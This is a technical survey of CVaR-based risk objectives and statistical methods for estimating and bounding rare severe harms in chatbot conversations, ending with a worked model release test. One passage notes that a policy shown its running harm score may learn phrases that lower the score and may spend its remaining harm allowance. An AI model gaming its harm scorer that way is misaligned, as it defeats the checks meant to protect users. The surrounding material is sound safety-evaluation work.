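A strategy that keeps α fixed and chooses, at every turn, the reply with the best CVaR from that point on can fail to reach either the best static CVaR, which applies the measure once to the whole conversation, or the best nested CVaR, which applies it again at every step. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which it reaches neither.

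### Tracking the harm so far

One remedy is to add the accumulated harm to the state and use the Rockafellar and Uryasev form of CVaR, which has a trial threshold η. For a fixed η, minimising CVaR means minimising the average excess over η, E[(H − η)₊], and an average can be split into separate decisions. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the standard version, which follows work by Bäuerle and Ott from 2011. The reward is zero until the end, when the policy receives a penalty for any excess over η. The developer then searches for the best η.

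Ni and Lai store the same information in a moving threshold. In terms of harm, the threshold starts at η and falls by the harm of each turn, so it equals the harm the conversation can still accumulate before its total passes η.

In the example, the best η is 4. In the calm state, the remaining allowance is 4. The cautious reply never exceeds it, while half the time the gamble exceeds it by 1.5, for an average excess of 0.75. The cautious reply is therefore better, as it was when judged from the start, so the plan no longer reverses.

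Suppose a calm conversation has already accumulated a harm of 3, so the allowance is 1. The cautious reply exceeds it by 3, while the gamble exceeds it by 4.5 half the time, an average of 2.25, so the gamble is better. The better choice switches at an allowance of 2.5. Two conversations with the same latest message can therefore need different replies, so the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on the history.

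Developers don't always want this behaviour. While a conversation's total harm stays below the threshold η, the objective doesn't penalise extra harm. Above η, it penalises every further point of harm in full, but the policy then minimises average harm regardless of the spread of outcomes. It may therefore take large risks with a user who has already been badly harmed, as long as those risks don't raise the average. Adding a term for average harm discourages mild harm below the threshold, but it doesn't discourage this risk-taking above it.

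Tracking a running total also works only if the conversation's score is a sum over turns. If the score is the maximum harm across turns, the state must include the highest harm so far. If a judge scores the finished transcript as a whole, the state may have to include the entire transcript so far.

### Adjusting the tail fraction at each step

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tried to track the implied tail fraction instead. When the conversation moves to a new state x′, the fraction changes from α to α·ξ(x′). The weights ξ are the worst-case weights from the reweighted form of CVaR, applied here to the possible next states. In the calm and distressed example, ξ is 4/3 for the distressed state and 2/3 for the calm one. This gives tail fractions of 1 and 0.5, and the CVaR of the cautious plan is

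0.5 × (4/3) × 10 + 0.5 × (2/3) × 4 = 8.0,

the same as before. Chow and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm that computes the best action for every combination of state and tail fraction, and so covers all values of α at once.

They also showed that, over several turns, static CVaR equals the worst expected cost when an adversary may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, provided that the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/α. In a conversation, those transitions include the user's answers, and simulated users may not answer as real users would. At α = 0.01 the limit is 100, so the adversary could make one answer 100 times as likely, or one answer at each of ten turns about 1.6 times as likely.

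Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the algorithm can choose a suboptimal policy. The rule for updating the tail fraction is correct for a fixed policy, but it can lead to errors when the algorithm uses it to choose actions.

The counterexample sets α = 0.5 and uses rewards, so higher values are better. Half of the episodes reach a state with a reward of 10. The other half reach a state where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

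- If the agent always takes the 0, the worst half of episodes all pay 0, so the CVaR is 0.
- If it always gambles, the worst half contains 20% of episodes at −50 and 30% at 10, so the CVaR is −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm reports 4. The CVaR of a fixed policy comes from the worst way to divide the tail between the two states. The algorithm instead lets the agent pick an action for each possible division and only then looks for the worst one. The gamble looks better when most of the tail falls in the state with the choice, because the tail fraction there is large, and taking the 0 looks better when less of the tail falls there. The algorithm can switch between the two actions, so it avoids the worst case of each.

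No real agent can switch like this, because the algorithm divides the tail only in its calculation, not during an episode. It assigns a tail fraction of 0.6 to the state with the choice. The two actions tie there, so the algorithm can choose the gamble even though the gamble's true CVaR is −14. A finer grid of tail fractions doesn't fix this.

Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the faulty result. Methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected, and VaR has its own valid decomposition. Whether the error affects a multi-turn CVaR method therefore depends on what the method adds to the state. If the method adds a tail fraction and uses that fraction to choose actions, a claim that it finds the best policy needs a separate proof.

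### Nested CVaR

Another option is to change the objective so that it does split into steps. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes how to build time-consistent measures from a chain of one-step measures. For CVaR, with h_t as the harm at turn t, the chain is

ρ_t = CVaR_α(h_t + ρ_{t+1}).

The developer works backwards from the last turn, treating the risk of the remaining conversation as an ordinary harm score.

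In the first example, the gamble's nested value is 3.67 in the calm state and (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 3.67)/0.75 = 7.89 from the start. The cautious reply's values are 4 and 8.0. The gamble is now better at both points, so the plan never reverses. However, the gamble's whole-conversation CVaR is 8.5, while the cautious plan's is 8.0. If the developer cares about the worst 75% of conversations, optimizing nested CVaR consistently leads to the wrong reply.

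Over many turns, nested CVaR usually becomes very cautious. Chow and colleagues explain that nested CVaR allows the worst to happen at every step, whereas static CVaR divides a fixed budget among the steps. Suppose each of ten turns independently has a 10% chance of adding a harm of 1. The mean total is 1. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is about 2.85, because the worst tenth of conversations mostly have two or three harmful turns. Nested CVaR is 10, the total harm when every turn goes wrong, which happens in one in ten billion conversations.

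The table shows how often a conversation would fall in the worst share α at every turn.

| α at each turn | 2 turns | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 24% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

A developer could use a milder α of 0.63 for each turn, so that the product over ten turns is about 0.01. But nested CVaR would then give little protection against harm that arises in a single turn. Suppose one turn has a 1% chance of a harm of 10 and the other nine are harmless. Static CVaR at α = 0.01 is 10, while nested CVaR at α = 0.63 is only 0.16, because the nine harmless turns contribute nothing.

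Nested CVaR can thus be far too cautious about harms spread across turns and not cautious enough about a harm concentrated in a single turn. It seems a poor default for conversations, where both kinds of harm occur and the number of turns varies from user to user.

### What changes with a language model

Much of the research on static CVaR deals with agents that see only their current state. Luo and Delage note that developers often accept policies that ignore the history because such policies are simpler. A language model already reads the whole transcript, so its replies can depend on the history. Once η is fixed, a developer can train the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving a single reward of −(H − η)₊ at the end of the conversation. The developer does not need to calculate a tail fraction for each turn.

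The policy normally has no access to the harm score, which comes from a separate cost model or judge. It would have to learn to estimate the harm done by its earlier replies from final rewards alone. A model that failed to detect that it was flattering someone at turn 3 may also fail to detect the accumulated harm at turn 12.

A developer could put the running score into the model's context, much as Guo and colleagues did with their conversation monitor. The scorer would then have to run during real conversations too, and a policy that sees its score after every reply may learn more quickly which phrases lower it. The policy could also learn to use up its remaining allowance of harm. If the model is shown anything, a warning only when the allowance is nearly gone is probably safer than the running score.

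Static CVaR gives a finished conversation the same value whether the developer divides it into turns or tokens, but nested CVaR becomes more pessimistic as the number of steps grows, because it averages over only the worst outcomes at each step.

When each token is a step, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so all the randomness within a reply comes from the policy. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies nested risk to these token-level steps. Even a mild setting of α = 0.99 per token compounds to a product of about 0.0066 over a 500-token reply and 0.000043 over a 1,000-token reply.

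When each turn is a step, the user's answers add a second source of randomness. Most of the planning problem comes from these answers, because the assistant can respond to what the user reveals. If an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the developer treats the completion as a single action, no later decision can reverse the original plan. Single-turn training therefore avoids time inconsistency within the episode, but it also can't teach a policy to account for harm in earlier turns.

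When the outcome is harm to one user over several weeks, each step is a whole conversation, and the running total has to carry over from one conversation to the next. Once a user had passed the threshold, a static objective would still minimise their average further harm, which may be the wrong way to treat somebody who has become dependent on the assistant.

For most chatbots, static CVaR over the whole conversation is more sensible because the policy can already use the history. The threshold should stay fixed while the developer collects a batch.

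### How much data a smaller tail needs

Ni and Lai's bounds on regret, the shortfall against the best policy, roughly indicate how much more data is needed as α falls. When the learner knows how the environment responds and the feedback is uncorrupted, the number of episodes K must grow in proportion to 1/α to keep the bound on average regret constant.

A learner that doesn't know how the environment responds has to estimate that too. For H steps, S states and A actions, Ni and Lai's bound then gains a term of the order

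(H/α)(SA + S√(AK)).

When K is large, the average per episode is about (H/α)·S·√(A/K), so K must grow in proportion to 1/α² to keep this average constant. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many episodes.

For a learner that can't generalise across conversations, the amount of data needed for nested CVaR can grow exponentially with the number of turns, while the bound for static CVaR grows only as a power of 1/α. At α = 0.1 over ten turns, for example, the nested value can depend on what the assistant does after nine bad turns in a row. This may happen in only one in a billion conversations, but the learner has to see it to find the right reply.

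Several of Ni and Lai's assumptions fail for dialogue:

- **A small, countable set of states.** Almost every transcript is unique. Even with only 100 kinds of user message and ten kinds of reply, there are about 10²⁹ possible transcripts by the tenth user message.
- **Additive rewards.** The total reward is a sum over steps, but a judge's score for a whole transcript needn't have this form.
- **One starting state.** Every episode begins in the same place, so there is no difference between pooled and per-context tails. Real users open with very different messages.
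- **A fixed reference.** It isn't clear how people should compare a conversation about suicide with a reference conversation about holiday plans.

Even when transcripts are grouped into a few types, the bound requires too many conversations to be practical. With 50 states, five actions, ten turns and α = 0.01, it takes about a trillion conversations to bring the transition term down to 0.1 per conversation, ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models generalise between similar conversations, so they may need far fewer. The comparison between 1/α and 1/α² is more useful than any absolute number from the bounds. It shows that a small tail fraction requires many more conversations when we don't know how users will respond.

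### Frictive Policy Optimization

Some dialogue researchers approach risk by giving the assistant more cautious options instead of changing how they aggregate harm. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, propose that a policy should first choose a type of move (answer, clarify, verify, redirect or refuse) and then write the words. They argue that standard training treats a clarifying question as a poor answer, when it may be the best way to prevent trouble later in the conversation.

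For each turn, their objective subtracts the expected risk and a penalty for interrupting the user from the task reward, then sums the results over the conversation. This is an average with a penalty for risk, although they describe it as risk-sensitive. It can therefore be split into one term per turn and is time-consistent, but many good conversations can still offset a terrible one.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy derive a rule for when to ask a clarifying question. With λ as the weight on interruptions and η, in their notation, as the weight on risk, the assistant should ask when

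λ × (cost of asking) < η × (reduction in expected future risk).

If both weights are 1, a question with a penalty of 0.2 is worth asking when it reduces the expected risk from 0.5 to 0.1. However, the rule leaves out the task reward that a direct answer would earn immediately, so it holds only when asking and answering directly do equally well on the task.

Since nobody can observe the true risk, they replace it with a weighted sum of four scores for a reply: misplaced confidence, contradiction of earlier statements, the severity of any safety violation, and how far the reply forces one reading of what the user wants. A fifth score rewards moves that reduce uncertainty. They suggest four ways to use these scores in training:

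- add them to the reward when the estimated risk is high
- use them to build pairs of better and worse replies
- rank several whole dialogues that start from the same context
- allow the policy to move further from its base model in contexts where the base model's behaviour looks dangerous.

Ranking whole dialogues is the most relevant method for harm that builds up over turns. The developer samples several dialogues from one context, adds up the scores in each, and subtracts the group's average. Training then makes dialogues above the average more likely and those below it less likely. This can penalise a slow drift that no single reply would reveal, but it targets average performance and gives no extra weight to the worst dialogues.

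The paper doesn't test whether its four methods work. It applies them all to one example, in which a person asks an agent to put a red block on "the tall stack next to the blue one" when there are two tall stacks and two blue blocks. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy rate each possible move as high or low on the five scores and conclude that the agent should ask which stack the person means. They also propose evaluation measures, such as how often a model asks for clarification when it needs to, but acknowledge that they have no large-scale results.

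The list of moves could still be useful with a tail objective. Planning over five moves is much easier than planning over all possible replies, and a clarifying question can reveal early whether a conversation is likely to end in the tail. But if a developer replaced the average with static CVaR, the rule for when to ask a clarifying question could no longer be the same at every turn, because it would also have to depend on how much harm the conversation had already done.

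## Estimating the tail when severe conversations are rare

If 0.1% of conversations are severe, a batch of 512 contains none about 60% of the time (0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60). A developer who checked only such a batch would see no problem, and a model updated on it would have no severe conversation to learn from.

### How many conversations it takes to measure a rate

If the rate of severe conversations is p, the probability that n independent conversations include no severe case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if a developer finds no severe case in n conversations, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations with no severe case, and more if any turn up.

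| Severe cases found | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence | Conversations needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A good model can easily fail a test that allows no severe cases. A model whose true rate of severe cases is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing none in 30,000 conversations.

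Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. For a rare event, the standard error (the typical error from having only a sample) is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of cases found. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore requires about 100 severe conversations, or about 100,000 conversations in total if the rate is 0.1%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that the same precision takes about ten million samples for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

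A developer comparing two models also needs a large sample, about 47,000 conversations with each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model has halved the rate of severe conversations from 0.1% to 0.05%.

### The standard error of CVaR

CVaR uses the scores as well as the counts, but only the scores in the tail. For a large sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[σ² + (1 − α)(VaR − CVaR)²] / (αn),

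where σ² is the variance of the scores within the tail. The αn in the denominator is the number of conversations in the tail. The σ² term reflects how much their scores differ. The other term reflects uncertainty about where the tail starts, since a sample may happen to contain too many or too few bad conversations.

The formula follows from a result in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011), which gives the variance of the CVaR estimate in terms of each outcome's excess over VaR, (H − VaR)₊. With g = CVaR − VaR, the excess averages αg across all conversations, and its square averages α(σ² + g²). The variance of the excess is therefore α[σ² + (1 − α)g²], and dividing by α²n gives the formula.

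With α = 0.01, a tail standard deviation of 2 and a gap of 2 between VaR and CVaR, the numerator is 4 + 0.99 × 4 = 7.96. The standard error is about 0.28 for 10,000 conversations and 1.25 for 512. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 80,000 conversations.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calculate the two terms together in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They raise every score below the estimated VaR to the VaR, take the variance of the resulting list, and divide it by α²n.

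### Heavy tails, repeat users and small samples

The formula can give a small standard error when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose 5% of conversations have a harm of 1, 0.02% have a harm of 100, and the rest have none. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 2.98. About 37% of samples of 5,000 contain no conversation with a harm of 100. In those samples, all 50 conversations in the tail have a harm of 1, so the estimated CVaR is 1 with a standard error of 0. The 3/n rule better reflects the uncertainty, because it allows for a rate of up to 0.06% for the worst harm, which would put the CVaR at 6.9.

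With an unlimited harm scale, the tail can be so heavy that the formula fails no matter how large the sample is. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) describes this with a tail index γ. The share of outcomes above a high score h falls roughly in proportion to h^(−1/γ), so a larger γ means a heavier tail. CVaR exists if γ is below 1, but the usual normal approximation requires finite variance, which means γ below ½. At γ = 0.6, collecting 100 times as many conversations reduces the typical error only about sixfold instead of tenfold. A scale with a maximum score avoids infinite variance, but it doesn't help if the sample contains no conversations with the top grade.

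Several conversations from one user also provide less information than the same number from different users. If each user contributes m conversations and the correlation between their excess scores is ρ, the variance of the CVaR estimate rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 10,000 conversations contain about as much information as 2,700 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.54. A developer can estimate this larger error by repeatedly drawing whole users at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the recalculated CVaR varies. Repeated replies to one prompt need the same treatment.

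Small samples also make the tail look milder on average. One way to estimate the tail average is to average the scores above a fixed threshold and report 0 if there are none. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) shows that, on average, this estimate is too low by the true tail average multiplied by the chance that no score passes the threshold. If 0.1% of conversations pass the threshold and their average harm is 10, the estimate from a batch of 512 averages about 4.

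Averaging the worst αn conversations avoids the empty tail but still underestimates CVaR on average. If harm scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.61. The average estimate is 5.19 with 100 conversations and 5.56 with 1,000. A developer who tests a new model on fewer conversations than the old one therefore biases the comparison slightly in the new model's favor.

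### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes severe replies common in the sample and then corrects for this. The developer samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, and gives each reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The weighted share of severe replies is an unbiased estimate of the original rate.

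Suppose severe replies have a probability of 0.1% under the original model and 20% under the proposal, and the relative probabilities among severe replies stay the same. Each severe reply then has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal contains about 200 severe ones, so the estimate of their original probability is 200 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is about 0.006 percentage points, and ordinary sampling would need about 250,000 replies to match it. The developer can use the same weights to estimate CVaR by sorting the replies from worst to best and stopping when the weights add up to αn.

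In practice, the method saves fewer samples because the proposal doesn't raise the probability of every severe reply equally. Suppose there are two kinds of severe reply, each with a probability of 0.05%, and the proposal raises the first to 20% but lowers the second to 0.005%. In about 95% of samples of 1,000, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is close to 0.05%, half the true rate. In the rest, it usually appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the method once will probably underestimate the rate. Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original model caps the weights at 10 but doesn't make the second kind much easier to find.

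In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five safety-trained models, using a less safe variant of each model as the proposal distribution. They first measured how much harm can be missed by checking a single answer. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around its safety training, and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 random samples. For a greedy answer, the model always picks the most probable next token.

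| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least for Olmo's replies. The column also counts a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as one with 5,000, so it shows that harmful answers are possible but not how likely they are.

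Importance sampling estimates that likelihood for each request. Angell and colleagues found that it matched 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

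The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Even when 10 of 10,000 ordinary samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful ordinary samples, so there is no sampled rate to compare with an estimate of one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

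An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, that probability was about one in a million for one request and 19% for its worst paraphrase. An evaluation therefore needs many prompts as well as many replies.

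### Sampling more often from risky prompts

A developer can also apply importance sampling to the prompts. Kim and colleagues did this for school maths problems, which they generated by varying the names and numbers in templates. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, for example, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b came from problems with the fraction 2/7. Once their method had learned which problems the model tended to fail, it needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

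Kim and colleagues knew the exact probability of every problem because they built the templates. Nobody knows these probabilities for real user messages, but a developer can divide the messages into groups and estimate each group's share of traffic. Suppose crises are 1% of traffic and 8% of them become severe, while only 0.02% of ordinary conversations do. The overall severe rate is then about 0.1%. If the developer samples 10,000 conversations at random, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.032 percentage points. If the developer instead samples 1,600 crises and 8,400 ordinary conversations, and weights each group by its share of traffic, the standard error falls to 0.017 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 36,000 conversations to match that.

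The saving is less than fourfold, even though crises produce 80% of the severe cases. Most of the remaining error comes from ordinary conversations, where failures are still very rare. Taking half of the sample from crises would raise the standard error to 0.020, because it would leave too few ordinary conversations.

### Forecasts from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets bigger. A developer can use it to extrapolate from fairly bad outcomes to worse ones that haven't appeared yet.

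*Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) belongs to a line of work that fits a curve to the scores above a moderately high threshold u. The curve has a scale s and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share ζ of conversations exceeds u, then for a smaller share α,

VaR = u + (s/ξ)[(ζ/α)^ξ − 1], and CVaR = (VaR + s − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

For example, suppose 5% of conversations have a harm above 2, and the fitted scale is 1. At α = 0.001, a shape of 0.2 gives a CVaR of 10.7 and a shape of 0.4 gives 19.4. A sample of 1,000 conversations has only 50 above the threshold, so the standard error of the shape is about 0.17, and the data can hardly distinguish the two shapes. The method also needs finely graded scores, because a scale with only mild, moderate and severe grades has nothing beyond severe to extrapolate to.

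*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that a model produces an unwanted output for each query in a set, then forecasts the highest p in a much larger set. It does this by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extrapolating.

A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, which give forecast probabilities of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

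In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

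The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key piece of information, and the average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Most of the main experiments instead measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but is a poor proxy for harm.

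Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that a fit to ten points depends on which queries were sampled. They also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which is a serious limitation for chatbots because people change how they use a model once they learn what it does. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen queries accurately, but they split their paraphrases at random, so almost every unseen query was probably a rewording of one in the evaluation set.

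These forecasts seem most useful as warnings, and they deserve less trust when they are reassuring. If the line suggests that one query in a million will reliably produce a severe reply, the developer has good reason to look for that query before release.

### Long conversations and simulated users

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. They outline an extension to several turns, in which the developer multiplies together the weights for each turn, but the product can quickly become too noisy to use.

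Suppose the original model gives a risky reply at 10% of turns and the proposal does so at 50%. A risky reply then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and any other reply has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Suppose also that each conversation has ten turns and only a risky reply at turn 5 can lead to severe harm. Using the proposal at turn 5 alone would cut the number of conversations needed by a factor of five. But the average squared weight at each of the other nine turns is 1.64, and 1.64⁹ is about 86, so using it at every turn requires about 86/5 ≈ 17 times as many conversations as ordinary sampling. Using the proposal at only one or two turns would avoid most of this noise, because replies from the original model have a weight of 1, but the developer would have to know which turns matter.

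The weights also don't correct for differences between simulated and real users. The same simulator plays the user for both the original model and the proposal, so the estimate converges on the rate of severe conversations with simulated users. Suppose a conversation becomes severe only if the user ignores three of the assistant's warnings in a row. If simulated users ignore each warning 20% of the time and real users 40%, the simulated rate is 0.8% and the real one 6.4%. Collecting more simulated conversations would make the estimate of 0.8% more precise but wouldn't move it toward 6.4%.

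A developer can check the simulator by comparing how often simulated and real users do things that are common enough to measure, such as ignoring one warning or returning to a rejected plan. If the rates differ, the developer probably can't trust the tail estimate. Matching rates are weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since the people in severe conversations may behave differently from other users.

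### Conformal tail risk control

The methods so far measure a tail. Conformal tail risk control, from Chen and colleagues, limits it by choosing which replies a model may send, without retraining the model. It sets a cut-off on an automatic harm score using a sample of human ratings:

1. For each prompt in the sample, the model writes several replies. The automatic scorer and human raters score all of them.
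2. For each possible cut-off, the developer keeps the replies whose automatic score is below it and records the worst human rating among them.
3. The developer calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. The developer chooses the highest cut-off for which the result, there and at every lower cut-off, stays within the limit.

In use, the model generates replies until one falls below the cut-off. If none does, it declines to answer.

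The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays within the limit. This holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, because the human ratings determine the cut-off. A poor scorer makes the cut-off stricter, so the model has to generate more replies or refuse more often.

The guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same population as the sample. Its main version is also a large-sample result, although Chen and colleagues promise a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction. They describe alternatives that hold for finite samples, but these are very cautious about small tails. With 6,000 rated prompts and 95% confidence, the simplest alternative assigns the maximum possible harm to the worst 1.8% of prompts, so at α = 0.01 its limit is the maximum score regardless of the data.

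Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with replies from Llama 2 7B. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and deliberately biased copies of it stood in for the automatic scorer. All three versions of the method kept CVaR within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes. The large-sample version needed the fewest replies, and the number needed fell as the two scorers agreed more closely. The experiment didn't test the worst 1% of outcomes or use ratings from real people.

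The method also assigns refusals a harm of 0. That is reasonable for toxic language, but it is wrong when a person in crisis needed an answer. Developers who use the method for mental health conversations should have people rate the refusals too.

### Worst-of-k scores

A simpler method is to sample k replies to each prompt, keep the worst score, and average those scores over prompts. Evaluators of medical models already report this average. HealthBench, OpenAI's test with 5,000 realistic health conversations, includes a measure of worst-case reliability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third.

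Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, applied the measure to six models. Each model answered 60 clinical questions ten times, and the score for each k was the expected worst score among k of the ten answers. As k rose to 10, the score of the best model, MedGPT, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 at small k to about 0.4. The ranking needs some caution because several of the researchers, including the first author, work for the company that makes MedGPT, and because DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own.

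Worst-of-k is easy to explain and requires no tail fraction, but it gives little weight to the most severe replies unless k is large. For harm scores, it equals a spectral measure with the weight kq^(k−1), applied to each prompt separately. At k = 10, this is the earlier power weight with λ = 9, and the worst 1% of replies get only about 10% of the total weight. They get half of it only when k reaches 69. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of a severe reply, ten samples per prompt will include one for only about 1% of prompts.

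The measure is therefore good at detecting when a model answers the same question unevenly, but it is weak evidence about rare severe harm. Like any tail measure computed separately for each context, it can also miss a model that is consistently bad for a small group of people. *CARM* (2026), which uses worst-of-k for maths problems, adds that the score doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

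### A release test for two models

Suppose a developer wants to replace a current model with a candidate. Before collecting any data, the developer fixes the following:

- **Conversations.** Both models hold one conversation from each of up to 40,000 starting contexts, which match the expected traffic and come from different users.
- **Scores.** Mild harm scores 1, moderate 3 and severe 15. Human reviewers check every conversation that the judge flags as moderate or severe, without knowing which model produced it.
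- **Conditions for release.** The upper end of the 95% interval for the candidate's severe rate must be below 0.1%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the candidate's CVaR minus the current model's, at α = 0.01, must be below 0.
- **Stopping rule.** The developer looks at the results after 20,000 contexts and again after 40,000. The candidate passes if it meets both conditions at the same look. It fails if the lower end of either interval is above its limit, or if it hasn't passed by the end.

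Each look at the data is another chance for a lucky result. The upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value about 2.5% of the time, so with two looks the chance of wrongly meeting a given condition is at most about 5%. If the developer took ten evenly spaced looks and stopped at the first interval that excluded 0, two identical models would appear to differ about 19% of the time.

The results could look like this, with mild conversations filling the rest of each tail:

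| | Current, 20,000 | Candidate, 20,000 | Current, 40,000 | Candidate, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations | 19 | 12 | 41 | 22 |
| Moderate conversations | 78 | 71 | 158 | 144 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 3.11 | 2.55 | 3.23 | 2.49 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

To get the candidate's final CVaR, the developer averages the worst 400 conversations, of which 22 are severe, 144 moderate and 234 mild. This gives (22 × 15 + 144 × 3 + 234)/400 = 2.49. The VaR is 1, so severe conversations exceed it by 14 and moderate ones by 2. The variance of the excess over all 40,000 conversations is 0.122. Dividing this by α²n = 4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.17.

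At the first look, the difference in CVaR between the candidate and the current model is −0.56, with an interval from −1.36 to 0.24. The candidate's severe rate is 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.105%. Each interval includes the limit set for that measure, so the test continues. At the second look, the difference in CVaR is −0.74, with an interval from −1.30 to −0.17, and the severe rate is 0.055%, with an interval from 0.034% to 0.083%. Both intervals are now below their limits, so the candidate passes.

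The interval for the difference treats the two sets of conversations as independent. Both models start from the same contexts, so some of those contexts will probably lead to bad conversations with both, and an interval that accounted for this would be narrower. If some users contributed several conversations, the developer would need to resample whole users to calculate both intervals.

A candidate that passes can still cause severe harm. At a rate of 0.055%, a million conversations would include about 550 severe ones, and the rate could be higher with real users if the test used simulated ones. The developer could first release the candidate to a small share of users and apply the same two conditions to their conversations, again fixing the number of looks in advance.

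## Training a policy against its worst outcomes

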